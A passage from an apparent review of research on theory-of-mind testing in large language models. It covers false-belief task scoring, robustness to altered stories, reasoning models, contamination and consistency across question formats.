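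The table also shows why an average over prompts would be misleading. A model that always names the real contents, whatever Sam believes, would still get 75% of the belief prompts right. GPT-4's 75% in this study is the percentage of whole tasks it solved, which is a much stricter measure.

### The scores, and how they fell

Kosinski tested eleven models, from GPT-1 (2018) to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Most solved none of the tasks. GPT-3 davinci-002 (January 2022) solved 5%, and GPT-3 davinci-003 (November 2022) solved 20%. ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) did no better than davinci-003, but GPT-4 solved 75%.

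Scores had been much higher in the March 2023 version, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, which had reversals but no true-belief controls. In that version, davinci-002 solved 70% of the tasks, davinci-003 90% and GPT-4 95%. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* cites scores of 35% for davinci-003 and 90% for GPT-4, which must come from an intermediate version.

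Kosinski traces the fall in davinci-003's score to two changes in the test. Revising the stories, as the journal's reviewers had recommended, lowered the score from 90% to 60%, and adding the true-belief controls lowered it to 20%. The model had not changed, so most of its apparent ability in early 2023 to attribute false beliefs disappeared when it also had to attribute true ones. GPT-4's score fell much less, which Kosinski reasonably takes as a sign that its answers are more robust.

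He also examined two tasks by giving GPT-4 the story one sentence at a time and sampling 1,000 continuations of each prompt. Before the story mentioned where the cat was, GPT-4 predicted that John would look in the box 61% of the time and in the basket 31%. Once John had put the cat in the basket, the share for the basket rose to nearly 100%, and it stayed there after Mark moved the cat. In the bag task, GPT-4 at first predicted that Sam would say "popcorn", then switched to "chocolate" as the story introduced the false label and mentioned that she didn't look inside. We would expect these results from a model whose answers depend on the character's evidence.

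The sampling also showed some uncertainty that doesn't appear in the main scores. In the version where Sam looks inside the bag, GPT-4 still had her report chocolate in 11.5% of the samples. For the main scores, Kosinski used the setting that nearly always produces the model's most likely continuation, so this story counts as a pass. Someone using the model with ordinary randomness would see the mistake about one time in nine.

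### What a score of 75% means

Suppose a model always gets the facts of the story right but guesses between two answers whenever a prompt concerns a belief. If the guesses are independent, it solves a task with probability

(1/2)⁸ = 1/256.

A model that also guesses at the facts must guess correctly 16 times, and its chance of doing so is (1/2)¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536. Even these figures overstate the chance of success, since a model completing a sentence can choose any word, not just one of two. Luck does not explain the score of davinci-003 or the higher score of GPT-4.

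Independence also lets us roughly estimate the success rate on single stories from the task score. If a model gets each story right with probability *p*, it solves a task with probability *p*⁸, so *p* is the eighth root of the task score. The success rate on single prompts is the sixteenth root of the task score.

| Task score | Implied success per story | Implied success per prompt |
|---|---|---|
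| 75% (GPT-4) | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| 20% (davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo) | 81.8% | 90.4% |

All-or-nothing scoring therefore magnifies small differences. GPT-4 solved 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks, but the implied success rates per story are much closer, at 98.7% and 93.8%.

However, the assumption of independence is certainly false. The eight stories in a task share their characters, objects and most of their wording, so a model that fails one is likely to fail others. The two prompts after a story depend on the same text. A model that follows a rule will also make the same mistake across tasks.

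Without the assumption, task scores give only a range for the share of stories a model got right. The 40 tasks contain 320 stories, and GPT-4 failed ten tasks. It got 310 stories right (96.9%) if it failed one story in each of those ten, and 240 (75%) if it failed all eight. For the models that solved 20% of the tasks, the range is 20% to 90%. Two models with the same task score could therefore be very different, with one making scattered errors and the other failing every story in which the character looks inside. This is another reason to report the score for each type of story separately.

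Forty tasks is also a fairly small number. Kosinski gives a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 84% for GPT-4, but an interval that narrow corresponds to 80 independent results. With 40, the usual formula gives about 62% to 88%. He also reports that, of the two kinds of task, GPT-4 did significantly better on unexpected contents (*p* = 0.01, where *p* is the probability of a difference this large if the two kinds were equally hard), but his test statistic matches 40 tasks of each kind. With the actual 20 of each, the same test gives a *p* of about 0.07, so the difference could well be chance.

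### Six-year-olds and a single factor

Kosinski describes GPT-4 as on a par with six-year-old children. The figures for children come from the 2001 meta-analysis, and no child took his tasks. He acknowledges that his scoring was stricter than is usual in studies of people. A six-year-old who had to get 16 continuations right on each task might well solve fewer than 75% of the tasks, especially as four- to six-year-olds make mistakes on true-belief stories in research that Kosinski cites. The comparison probably understates GPT-4's performance, but it is too loose to assign the model an age.

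He also found that the models' scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.98, and suggested that a single factor, such as the ability to detect a false belief, drives both. A theory of mind predicts a positive correlation. But the models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and most scored zero on both kinds of task. In a group this varied, a high correlation is only weak evidence of a shared ability.

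### What the design leaves open

Kosinski's controls cover only the ways of forming a true belief that he thought of. A model with the rule "repeat the label, unless the character looks inside or someone tells her the truth" would solve every one of Kosinski's unexpected-contents tasks. The rule is sensible, since looking and being told are two of the main ways people find things out, but it gives the wrong answer if Sam smells the popcorn, or if the bag is transparent, as in one of Tomer Ullman's altered stories. Kosinski argues that a superficial pattern is unlikely to produce the right answers across eight closely matched stories, and he is surely right about simple patterns. But a model trained on millions of stories may have learned more complex ones, which is why Pang and colleagues want further tests for associative learning.

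Some of the failures are doubtful too. In one task, a detective forms a belief about whether a container holds bullets or pills, and a model's answer might be that he expects to find "valuable evidence". Kosinski counted such answers as wrong, although he notes that they were not clearly wrong and that a further prompt could have resolved the ambiguity.

### More than one mind at a time

Kosinski's stories concern what one character believes about the world. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested beliefs about beliefs, as when Nadia thinks that Tom hopes that Omar knows about the letter. They wrote seven stories and asked models and people to judge statements about them as true or false. Some statements ranged from order 2, which involves one mind besides the reader's own, to order 6, and others tested memory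 for the facts of the story.

GPT-4 judged 89% of the statements about mental states correctly, and the human score was 90%. More than 29,000 people each judged one statement, and Street and colleagues counted a statement as correct for humans if most of the people who judged it were right. The human score is therefore not the accuracy of a typical person. If 60% of people had judged each statement correctly, the human score would have been 100%.

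Street and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 outperforms adults at order 6, by 93% to 82%. But the difference was not significant in their own test, and the figures rest on only 14 statements, each presented in four ways. At order 5, adults did significantly better, by 98% to 82%. In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, they credited the best models with "a generalised capacity for ToM". They dropped that phrase from the published abstract, and the narrower claim fits the evidence better. The GPT-4 results are from January 2024, earlier than the publication date suggests.

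### Whether the tests still separate models

By 2024, ordinary false-belief stories were too easy for the better models. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 matched or beat them on false beliefs. According to *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, the people and all the models in that study, including GPT-3.5, scored near the maximum on these stories. *ToMBench* (2024) also found GPT-4 ahead of people on false beliefs, though the best model was about 11 points behind them across a wider set of social abilities.

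GPT-3.5's result is striking because ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, a model of the same family, solved only 20% of Kosinski's tasks. The stories were different, but the controls and the all-or-nothing scoring probably explain much of the gap, as they did for davinci-003. A false-belief score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what else the model had to get right. Most of the 58 papers covered in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) rely on false-belief tests, so this problem affects much of the research.

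The evidence on newer models is less specific. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes the stronger commercial models as scoring at or sometimes above the human average on standardised tests, but leaves open whether the ability generalises. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) gives some reason for doubt, because it found that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did poorly at choosing suitable actions in a simulated situation, and no better with simple beliefs than with beliefs about beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann reviewed the debate in *Understanding Large Language Models* (July 2026) and named no model newer than GPT-4 in their discussion of theory of mind.

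A leading model of 2026 would very likely pass the plain stories, so they would do little to distinguish it from other leading models. Repeating Kosinski's study unchanged would not settle how well it would do under his scoring, because his stories have been public since 2023 and may have been in a newer model's training text. A fair test would need new stories with the same kinds of controls, and a group of people scored by the same rule.

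## Testing robustness to small changes in the story

If a model answers ordinary false-belief stories correctly, the next step is to test it on modified versions. Its answer should change when the correct answer changes and otherwise stay the same. Most of the published evidence concerns changes that alter the correct answer, and much of it goes back to eight stories that the psychologist Tomer Ullman wrote in reply to Kosinski's first preprint.

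### Ullman's eight stories

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, started from Kosinski's stories about Sam's mislabelled bag of popcorn and John's cat. Ullman tested GPT-3.5, which had performed best in a preprint comparing such models with nine-year-old children, and recorded the probability it gave to each possible next word. The model did well on the original stories, giving a 99% probability to "chocolate" as what Sam believes is in the bag and 98% to "basket" as where John thinks the cat is.

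Ullman then altered each story in four ways so that these answers were no longer correct, and asked two questions about each version. For the bag, he asked what Sam believes is inside and what she loves eating, given that she is delighted to have found the bag. For the cat, he asked where the character thinks it is and where he will look for it. The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 still assigned to the original answer.

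| Alteration | Why the original answer no longer fits | Belief question | Eating or looking question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam can see the popcorn | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | The label tells her nothing | 98% | 78% |
| A friend tells Sam that the bag holds popcorn | Sam believes her friend | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | She knows what she put in it | 87% | 63% |
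| The cat's containers are transparent | John can see the cat when he comes in | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box | John looks around the room and can see it | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John believes him | 97% | 94% |
| The questions are about Mark | Mark moved the cat himself | 99% | 54% |

All eight alterations test whether the model's answer depends on the evidence available to the character. That evidence comes from sight in three of them (the transparent bag, the transparent containers and the cat on the box), from what somebody says in two, and from the character's own actions in two. The eighth, in which Sam cannot read, only removes evidence. GPT-3.5 preferred the original answer on 15 of the 16 questions.

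The exception was the question of what Sam loves eating when the bag is transparent, where "popcorn" led "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. Ullman at first reported a failure here too, but later traced it to a double space before one sentence in his prompt. With the extra space, "chocolate" led by 53% to 39%.

An extra space doesn't change what Sam can see, so Ullman had accidentally tested an answer-preserving change, and GPT-3.5 failed it. This is only one prompt on one model, but it suggests caution about close results, such as the 54% for where Mark will look, which might also have changed if the prompt had been typed slightly differently. The belief questions are much firmer evidence, because the original answer never fell below 87%.

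Some of the stories have flaws. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no reason to expect popcorn either, so no completion is clearly right. The cat stories keep Kosinski's closing remark that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. This remark is odd in the version where Mark has phoned to tell John. In the version about Mark, the remark covers both men, and a reader could take it to mean that Mark has forgotten moving the cat.

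Still, the flaws don't explain all the failures. Nothing in the story where Sam fills the bag herself suggests that she has forgotten what she put in it. GPT-3.5 also got the answer wrong when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room and that the cat's tail is sticking out of the box.

### Which step goes missing

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Natalie Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's alterations more systematically to Kosinski's stories. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) reported in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered correctly only 18.8% of the time when the container in an unexpected-contents story was transparent. The result is more surprising for GPT-4, which had solved 90% of Kosinski's unexpected-contents tasks, including their true-belief controls.

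Pi and colleagues used a method called SCALPEL to investigate why the models failed. To answer correctly when the container is transparent, a reader has to infer that people can see through it, that someone who reads the label will also look at the container, and that someone who looks will recognise what is inside. SCALPEL writes these inferences into the story one at a time. If accuracy rises when the story states an inference, the model was probably failing to make that inference on its own.

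They used fourteen of Shapira and colleagues' stories. In one of them, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each model answered every version of every story 20 times.

| What the story includes | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
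| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | – | 27% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |

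Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference. Saying that Anna looks at the container helped, but both models still chose the label more than half the time. GPT-4 reached 90% only when the story said that she recognises the contents.

Pi and colleagues added the versions about "what it says" and "visualises" after seeing this result, to check whether any longer sentence, or any mention of a mental act, would have helped as much. Neither did. The table has gaps because OpenAI had by then withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 they were using. The order of events also mattered little. Ullman had noticed that GPT-3.5 was especially likely to go wrong when the character read the label at the end of the story, but in this experiment GPT-4 did only four points better when the character looked last.

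Pi and colleagues reasonably describe the missing step as a common-sense inference, but it is hard to separate from theory of mind. Someone with a theory of mind should be able to go from "she looks at the ice cream" to "she knows it is ice cream", since this is attributing a belief based on what a person has seen. The successful edit removed the need for this inference by telling GPT-4 what Anna knew, and the model could then usually work out what she loved eating. So the June 2023 version of GPT-4 could use a mental state given in the story, but often failed to infer one from what the character had seen.

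### People make some of the same mistakes

Ullman assumed that anyone with a theory of mind would find his alterations easy. James Strachan and colleagues checked this in a supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They used three stories, about the cat, a carton of orange juice and some chocolate biscuits, each unaltered and with each of the four alterations from the cat story. They gave each of 757 people a single story, so about 50 people read each version. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, answered each version 15 times.

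People also failed when the containers were transparent and when the object was on something rather than in it. They tended to say the character would look where she had left the object. They did better when another character had told her about the move, and when the question was about the person who had moved the object. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the two versions that people failed and the one in which the character had been told. LLaMA2-70B did about as badly, except that it consistently passed the version about the person who had moved the object. Hu and colleagues note that the models did significantly worse than people on these altered stories.

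This makes the version with the message the clearest evidence against those models. Mia texts Lucy that she is going to move the juice to the fridge, and Lucy believes her. People could generally follow this story, which requires no knowledge of glass or how objects rest on one another, but the models still predicted that Lucy would look in the cupboard.

Strachan and colleagues point out that people failed where the character's belief could change only after she came back into the room. They did better on versions where she already held the relevant belief before she returned. The wording of the question may have made this worse. People were asked where Lucy will look for the juice when she comes home, and they may have pictured her at the front door, already planning to go to the cupboard. They may also have reasoned that nobody looks for something in plain view, so the question must be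 about where she expects it to be. Either line of thought leads to the answer "the cupboard" without any misunderstanding of Lucy.

In the published *Peer Review Information*, one of the journal's reviewers is unconvinced that the human errors excuse the models, objecting that the models seem much worse than people and asking whether people go wrong in the same way. The reviewer also rejects the argument that the altered stories unfairly require physical knowledge. The ordinary Sally-Anne story requires it too, since the reader has to know that Sally can't see into a room she has left.

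Strachan and colleagues replied that the failures were hard to interpret, because a model might be following a familiar script or might not understand transparency. Every false-belief story involves some physics, so the mention of transparency isn't enough to excuse a failure. But a model that passes the ordinary story has shown it can handle what that story requires, and transparent containers add a new requirement. Researchers can measure how much difficulty this adds by asking about transparency separately. SCALPEL partly did this, and found that explaining the word "transparent" didn't help.

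The reviewer also proposed a change that does not involve transparency. Anna leaves concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse and goes to the bathroom. Beth only thinks about taking them out while Anna is away, then moves them to the front pocket after Anna returns. GPT-4 wrongly said that Anna would check the side pocket. The reviewer acknowledged that psychologists who had read many Sally-Anne stories might skim this one and make the same mistake, which is a good reason to test it on people first.

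### Reasoning models on new stories

All these models date from 2023 or earlier. Since then, companies have released reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) to write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) introduces one new story for each of Ullman's alterations, because the originals might have been in newer models' training data.

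The models tested were GPT-5, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude, which was run with thinking on and with thinking off. An answer earned full marks if the answer and the reasoning were both correct, and half marks if the reasoning was nearly correct or the model corrected itself when asked to explain its answer. Each story had two questions, and the table shows the average score across them.

| Story | Claude, thinking on | Claude, thinking off | GPT-5 | Grok 3 mini | DeepSeek R1 |
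|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys in a see-through shoe box | 100% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| A driver who cannot read a road sign | 100% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| A friend who says to ignore the label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| A label the character wrote himself | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| A flower moved from a transparent bag to an aquarium | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| A flower moved from *on* a chest to *on* a suitcase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
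| A phone call about the move | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All the reasoning models handled the phone call, which GPT-4 could not. Claude with thinking on got full marks on every story except the two about transparent containers and "on". With thinking off, it got 70% of the available marks on the same five stories. This gap suggests that writing out the steps helped, and comparing Claude with itself is fairer than comparing it with another company's model. But de Haan and colleagues tested each alteration with only one story, and they don't say how many times they ran each one.

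One error shows how Claude lost marks with thinking off. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes a label, and then reads "nike shoes" on it. Claude answered that the label would override his memory of what he had just put in the box. Asked why, it changed its answer and said that Jake would remember the toys. De Haan and colleagues take this to mean that the model had the ability but had failed to find the right line of reasoning. They may be right, but the follow-up question was also a hint that the first answer was wrong. Claude seems to have treated it as a correction, since it began its second answer with "You're right to question this!"

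Nearly every model failed two of the stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent plastic bag of water and leaves for school, and Lin moves the flower to an aquarium. In the other, Adu leaves the flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In both stories, Adu then comes back and enters the room, and the models have to say where he will look for the flower and where he thinks it is. De Haan and colleagues count the original location as a wrong answer. They suggest that the models failed because a reader has to picture the scene to notice that Adu can see the flower.

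A simpler explanation is that the original location is a reasonable answer. Neither story says that Adu looks around, although John does in Ullman's version with the cat on the box. Both say that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. De Haan and colleagues didn't test the stories on people, but most people failed the same two alterations in the supplement by Strachan and colleagues. A model that answered as they did would score zero. Claude's reasoning summary for the chest story did describe it as a "classic false belief task", so Claude may well have been following a script, but the people may have been doing the same.

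The road-sign story also lacks the information needed to answer one of its questions. Jake, who cannot read, wants to drive to Leiden and passes a sign with directions. GPT-5 scored zero on the question of which way he will turn, but the story gives no basis for an answer. In the story about the friend's advice, the models were asked whether it was true that Jake, a shoe enthusiast, was delighted to find the box. DeepSeek R1 alternated between treating his delight as a fact of the story and treating it as the claim it had to judge.

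### When more reasoning produces more false beliefs

De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues on ParaphrasedToMi, a set of stories modelled on the Sally-Anne task but with more varied wording. In some of the stories, the character's belief is true. The table shows some of the scores. o1 and o3-mini are early reasoning models from OpenAI, and GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. "Effort" is how much reasoning the user asks for.

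| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

De Haan and colleagues cite these results as further evidence that reasoning makes models more robust. The reasoning models do score higher on average, but when o3-mini reasoned at greater length, its score rose by 37 points on false beliefs and fell by 37 points on true ones. It seems to have become more likely to answer as if the character was mistaken. On a test with only false-belief stories, this would have looked like a large improvement in theory of mind.

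The full version of o1 behaved differently. Its score on true-belief stories rose from 37% to 49% as its reasoning effort increased, while its score on false-belief stories stayed above 95%. De Haan and colleagues give no human scores for these stories, so some of the true-belief ones may confuse people too. These models are also old, and newer ones have overtaken even GPT-5, so the scores don't describe the leading models of late 2026.

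### Extra demands and misleading wording

Hu and colleagues, including Ullman himself, give several reasons why a model might fail an altered story even if it has theory of mind. Altered stories often add an auxiliary demand, which is something a test item requires besides the ability being tested, such as knowing that glass is transparent or keeping track of many characters over a long story. Bloom and German raised the same problem with the tests psychologists give children.

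This problem is likely to grow as models improve, because researchers have to write more elaborate stories to catch them out, and such stories are more demanding in every way. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend listing each test's auxiliary demands and including control conditions that check whether a model can meet them. Their advice depends on the purpose of the test, though. A company building a chatbot for people in distress may reasonably want it to understand them however complicated their situation is, but a scientist studying theory of mind in particular needs a test that better isolates that ability.

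The wording of a story can also mislead. Psychologists originally acted out false-belief tasks with dolls, and a child watching dolls can ignore whatever seems unimportant, but readers of a written story expect each sentence to be there for a reason. Hu and colleagues imagine a version of the transparent-bag story that adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag. This is obvious, so a reader may wonder why the story mentions it and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label.

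In one of Shapira and colleagues' stories, a hard drive contains audio files but is labelled "video files". The story introduces the label with the words "yet, confusingly". An engineer's boss then tells her what is on the drive and that she should ignore the label. The right answer is that she expects audio, but "confusingly" has already led the reader to expect that somebody will be confused. Shapira and colleagues suspected that training models to be cooperative in conversation makes them pay too much attention to a false label just because the story mentions it.

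These objections apply fully to the results with transparent containers, where people failed too. They apply much less to the text message about the orange juice, because people read the same words as the models and did better. Misleading wording may affect models more than people, but that would still be a failure of robustness, because it would mean the models were worse at ignoring an irrelevant cue and attending to what Lucy knew.

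Models can also pass for the wrong reasons. In another of Hu and colleagues' examples, Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. If the two rooms were swapped, a model relying on that association would still predict the kitchen, which would now be wrong.

### Training on the test

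Ullman's stories have been public since early 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them, a problem researchers call contamination. Hu and colleagues worry especially about "training away", a form of contamination in which a developer updates a model on the particular items it failed without changing how it solves such problems. In their multiplication example, the developer would add each missing product to the lookup table, so the system would give more right answers without learning to multiply.

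Writing new stories is only a temporary solution. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, researchers have to send the company their stories, and the company may use them for training. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend open models, which researchers can download and keep unchanged.

It is hard to tell how far these failures have been trained away. Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the altered stories between October 2023 and February 2024, well after Ullman published his, and it still failed. The stories by de Haan and colleagues are new, but some stay close to Ullman's. In both versions of the testimony story, for instance, a friend says what is inside and adds "ignore the label". A model that had learned Ullman's story could have done better on this one as a result.

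However, their results don't look like simple memorisation. Ullman published the transparent and "on" stories in the same paper as the others, with the answers he considered correct. If the reasoning models had learned that paper's answers, they should have improved on those stories too. But they kept failing those stories, which people also fail, and improved on the alterations that people find manageable.

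### A worked design for a sounder test

A better test could use pairs of stories that differ in one relevant respect. Suppose Leila leaves her passport in a folder on the desk and goes to work. While she is at work, Marek moves the passport to a folder on the shelf. She comes home and stops in the doorway, and the researcher asks where she thinks the passport is at that moment. Fixing the moment, and asking what she thinks instead of where she will look, avoids the ambiguity in the earlier stories. The researcher also leaves out words such as "yet" and "confusingly", and any remark that Leila doesn't know what happened.

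| Pair | Version | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The original story, with folders made of thick card | Desk |
| Wording | The same events with new names, a different object and different phrasing | Desk |
| Phone call | Marek phones Leila and says he has moved her passport to the shelf folder | Shelf |
| Phone call | Marek phones Leila and says he has moved her bicycle to the shed | Desk |
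| Sight | Leila looks at both folders from the doorway, and they are clear plastic | Shelf |
| Sight | Leila looks at both folders from the doorway, and they are thick card | Desk |

The wording pair changes the story but not the correct answer. Each of the other pairs combines a change that alters the correct answer with a control that looks very similar. The call about the bicycle is as long as the call about the passport and is also about something Marek has moved, so a model can't succeed by changing its answer whenever the phone rings. In half of the stories, the passport starts on the shelf and moves to the desk, which deals with the problem of forks and kitchens.

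A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both versions correctly. The next table shows how often some simple strategies would earn that credit.

| Strategy | Wording | Phone call | Sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the place where Leila left the passport | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Name the place where the passport is now | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name the place where she left it, unless somebody phones | 100% | 0% | 0% |
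| Guess between the two places | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Follow what she hears, but ignore what she sees | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The researcher reports the three scores separately.

The model also needs comprehension checks, each in a fresh conversation so that it doesn't serve as a hint. Some are about the plot, such as where the passport is now and what Marek said on the phone. For the clear folders, a useful check replaces Leila with a camera in the doorway and asks whether the passport would be visible in a photograph. This tests whether the model understands what can be seen from the doorway, without asking about beliefs. If a model says that the camera would show the passport on the shelf but that Leila, looking from the same spot, thinks it is on the desk, a failure to understand that the folders are clear can't explain its mistake about Leila.

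People should answer the same questions. Sixty stories in six versions each make 360 items. Getting 20 responses to each item would take 7,200 responses, or 1,200 people if everyone reads six different stories. The researcher can then drop any story whose intended answer most people reject. A second group should provide the human score, because dropping the stories that the first group got wrong would automatically raise that group's score.

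The number of stories matters more than the number of times a model answers each one. Pi and colleagues collected 280 answers per version from each model, but these came from only fourteen stories. Repeating a story shows only how much the model's answers to that story vary. If a model solves 54 of 60 phone-call pairs, it scores 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82% to 98%. That is precise enough to distinguish a model that usually follows Leila's evidence from one that is guessing, but not to detect a difference of a few percentage points between a model and people.

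Finally, the stories should stay unpublished until testing is over. An open model can run on the researcher's own computer, where nobody else will see them. For a closed model, the researcher can use half of the stories now, then give both halves to the next version the company releases. If the new version does clearly better on the half the company already received, and the two halves were equally difficult for people, the company has probably trained on that half.

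## Testing consistency across question formats and settings

Robustness tests ask much the same question about altered stories, but a researcher can also ask different questions about the same story. If a model has inferred that Nadia thinks the letter is in the drawer, its answers to every question about her should be consistent with her having that belief.

### Several questions about one belief

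For the story of Nadia and the letter, a researcher could ask these questions, each in a fresh conversation:

- Where does Nadia think the letter is?
- Will Nadia look first in the drawer or in Tom's coat?
- Does Nadia know that the letter is in Tom's coat?
- Nadia opens the drawer and finds it empty. Is she surprised?
- Nadia goes straight to the drawer. Why?

Some of these questions are about what Nadia thinks and others about what she does or feels, and only some offer a choice of answers. It is best to ask each question both with and without options, so that if a model's answers conflict, the researcher can tell which difference is responsible.

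The researcher should also decide beforehand which belief each answer implies. For example, "the drawer" in answer to the first question and "yes, she is surprised" in answer to the fourth both imply a belief that the letter is in the drawer. The researcher can then calculate accuracy, the share of answers that are right, and agreement, the share of stories on which the answers imply the same belief. A model that always attributes the wrong belief to Nadia could score 0% on accuracy and 100% on agreement.

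Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how often a model's answers agree across formats. Suppose a model answers two questions about each of 100 stories, one in each format. Each question has two possible answers, and the model gets 80 stories right in each format. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| | Same mistakes in both formats | Unrelated mistakes | No shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
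| Right in both formats | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Right only about what she thinks | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Right only about where she will look | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Wrong in both formats | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Answers agree | 100 | 68 | 60 |

If a model's accuracies in two formats are *a* and *b*, the share of stories it gets right in both is at least *a* + *b* − 1 and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. The range widens quickly with more questions. If a model answers each of five questions correctly on 80% of stories, it could get all five right on anywhere from none of the stories to 80% of them. If its mistakes on the different questions were unrelated, the share would be about 33%.

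The middle column shows the baseline. If getting one question right had nothing to do with getting the other right, the answers would still agree on 68 stories. If a model answers both questions from one inferred belief, its answers should agree on many more. Agreement slightly above the baseline is weak evidence of this, because some stories are harder than others however the researcher phrases the question, and that alone would raise agreement.

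### Open and closed questions

In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, an early comparison of question formats, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) gave Sally-Anne stories and Strange Stories to eleven models and to 37 children aged 7 and 8. Each story came with a closed question, such as where Sally will look, and an open one, such as "Why?". The closed question was worth one point, and two raters gave up to two points for the explanation. Another 36 children, aged 9 and 10, judged statements about longer stories as true or false.

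GPT-4 did better than the children overall. However, the younger children scored only 45% on the simpler Sally-Anne stories, which is low for their age. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the children had to read the stories on a screen and type their answers, and that having to explain those answers made the test harder than usual. GPT-4's higher score is therefore weak evidence that it has a seven-year-old's understanding of other minds.

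Across the three tests, the researchers found no sign that models did better on one kind of question. The models that struggled with closed questions also struggled with open ones. This is evidence that the formats agree about whole models, but two formats can rank eleven models in the same order even if each model gets different stories right in each format. Some of the agreement on the Sally-Anne stories also came from the test's design. Before asking a chatbot "Why?", the researchers put its earlier answer into the prompt, so a chatbot that had answered "the basket" then had to explain a wrong answer.

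One model, GPT-3 davinci-003, does seem to have been sensitive to format. It scored poorly in van Duijn and colleagues' tests, although it had solved 90% of the tasks in the March 2023 version of Kosinski's preprint. They think this is probably because Kosinski had it complete sentences, while they asked it questions. The two studies also used different stories and scoring, so this explanation remains a guess.

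### Every question about one conversation

Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues built a much stricter test, FANToM, in 2023. Several people chat, and one of them typically leaves, misses some information and comes back. The model reads the whole conversation and then has to say what that person believes about the missed information, which participants could answer a question about it, and who has access to it. Some questions are multiple choice or yes-or-no, and others need a list of names or a free answer. In the strictest score, the model gets credit only if it correctly answers all the questions about the same information.

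Of the models tested in 2023, GPT-4 had the best strict score, at 12.3%. Graduate students scored 87.5% and did about equally well on every kind of question. In an informal 2026 rerun on 174 of the 870 sets of questions, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 is roughly 60% to 74%, so newer models have closed most of the gap but still score below the students.

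The comparison could be off in either direction. A small language model graded the new answers, while the human score comes from the original grading, which matched text and could misjudge free answers. The questions have also been public since 2023. At least one answer the benchmark counts as correct is doubtful. In that question, Elena hears about Collin's New Year tradition and leaves. Nina then arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the benchmark, Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he thinks she does, which is reasonable if he has mistaken her for Elena.

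In the rerun, models did much better when choosing between two beliefs than when listing everyone who knew something. This could mean that the models lack a stable picture of who knows what, but lists are also harder to get entirely right. A model that is right about each of five people 95% of the time will get the whole list right only 77% of the time. Scoring each name separately would help distinguish these explanations.

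The type of mistake is also informative. Claude Opus 4.8 treated a man called Nathaniel as if he had heard a story told before he arrived, which is a mistake about the evidence available to him. In another conversation, GPT-5.5 gave too short a list, apparently because it counted only people who had said something to show that they knew. This looks more like caution about whom to list.

The advantage of two-option belief questions in the rerun doesn't extend to every recent model. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models FANToM questions with two options each. GPT-5.6-Luna, a low-cost model run with little reasoning, got 77.4% of the questions about who knows what right, but only 24.2% of the questions about beliefs. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have systematically chosen the wrong belief.

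### Knowing, acting and judging

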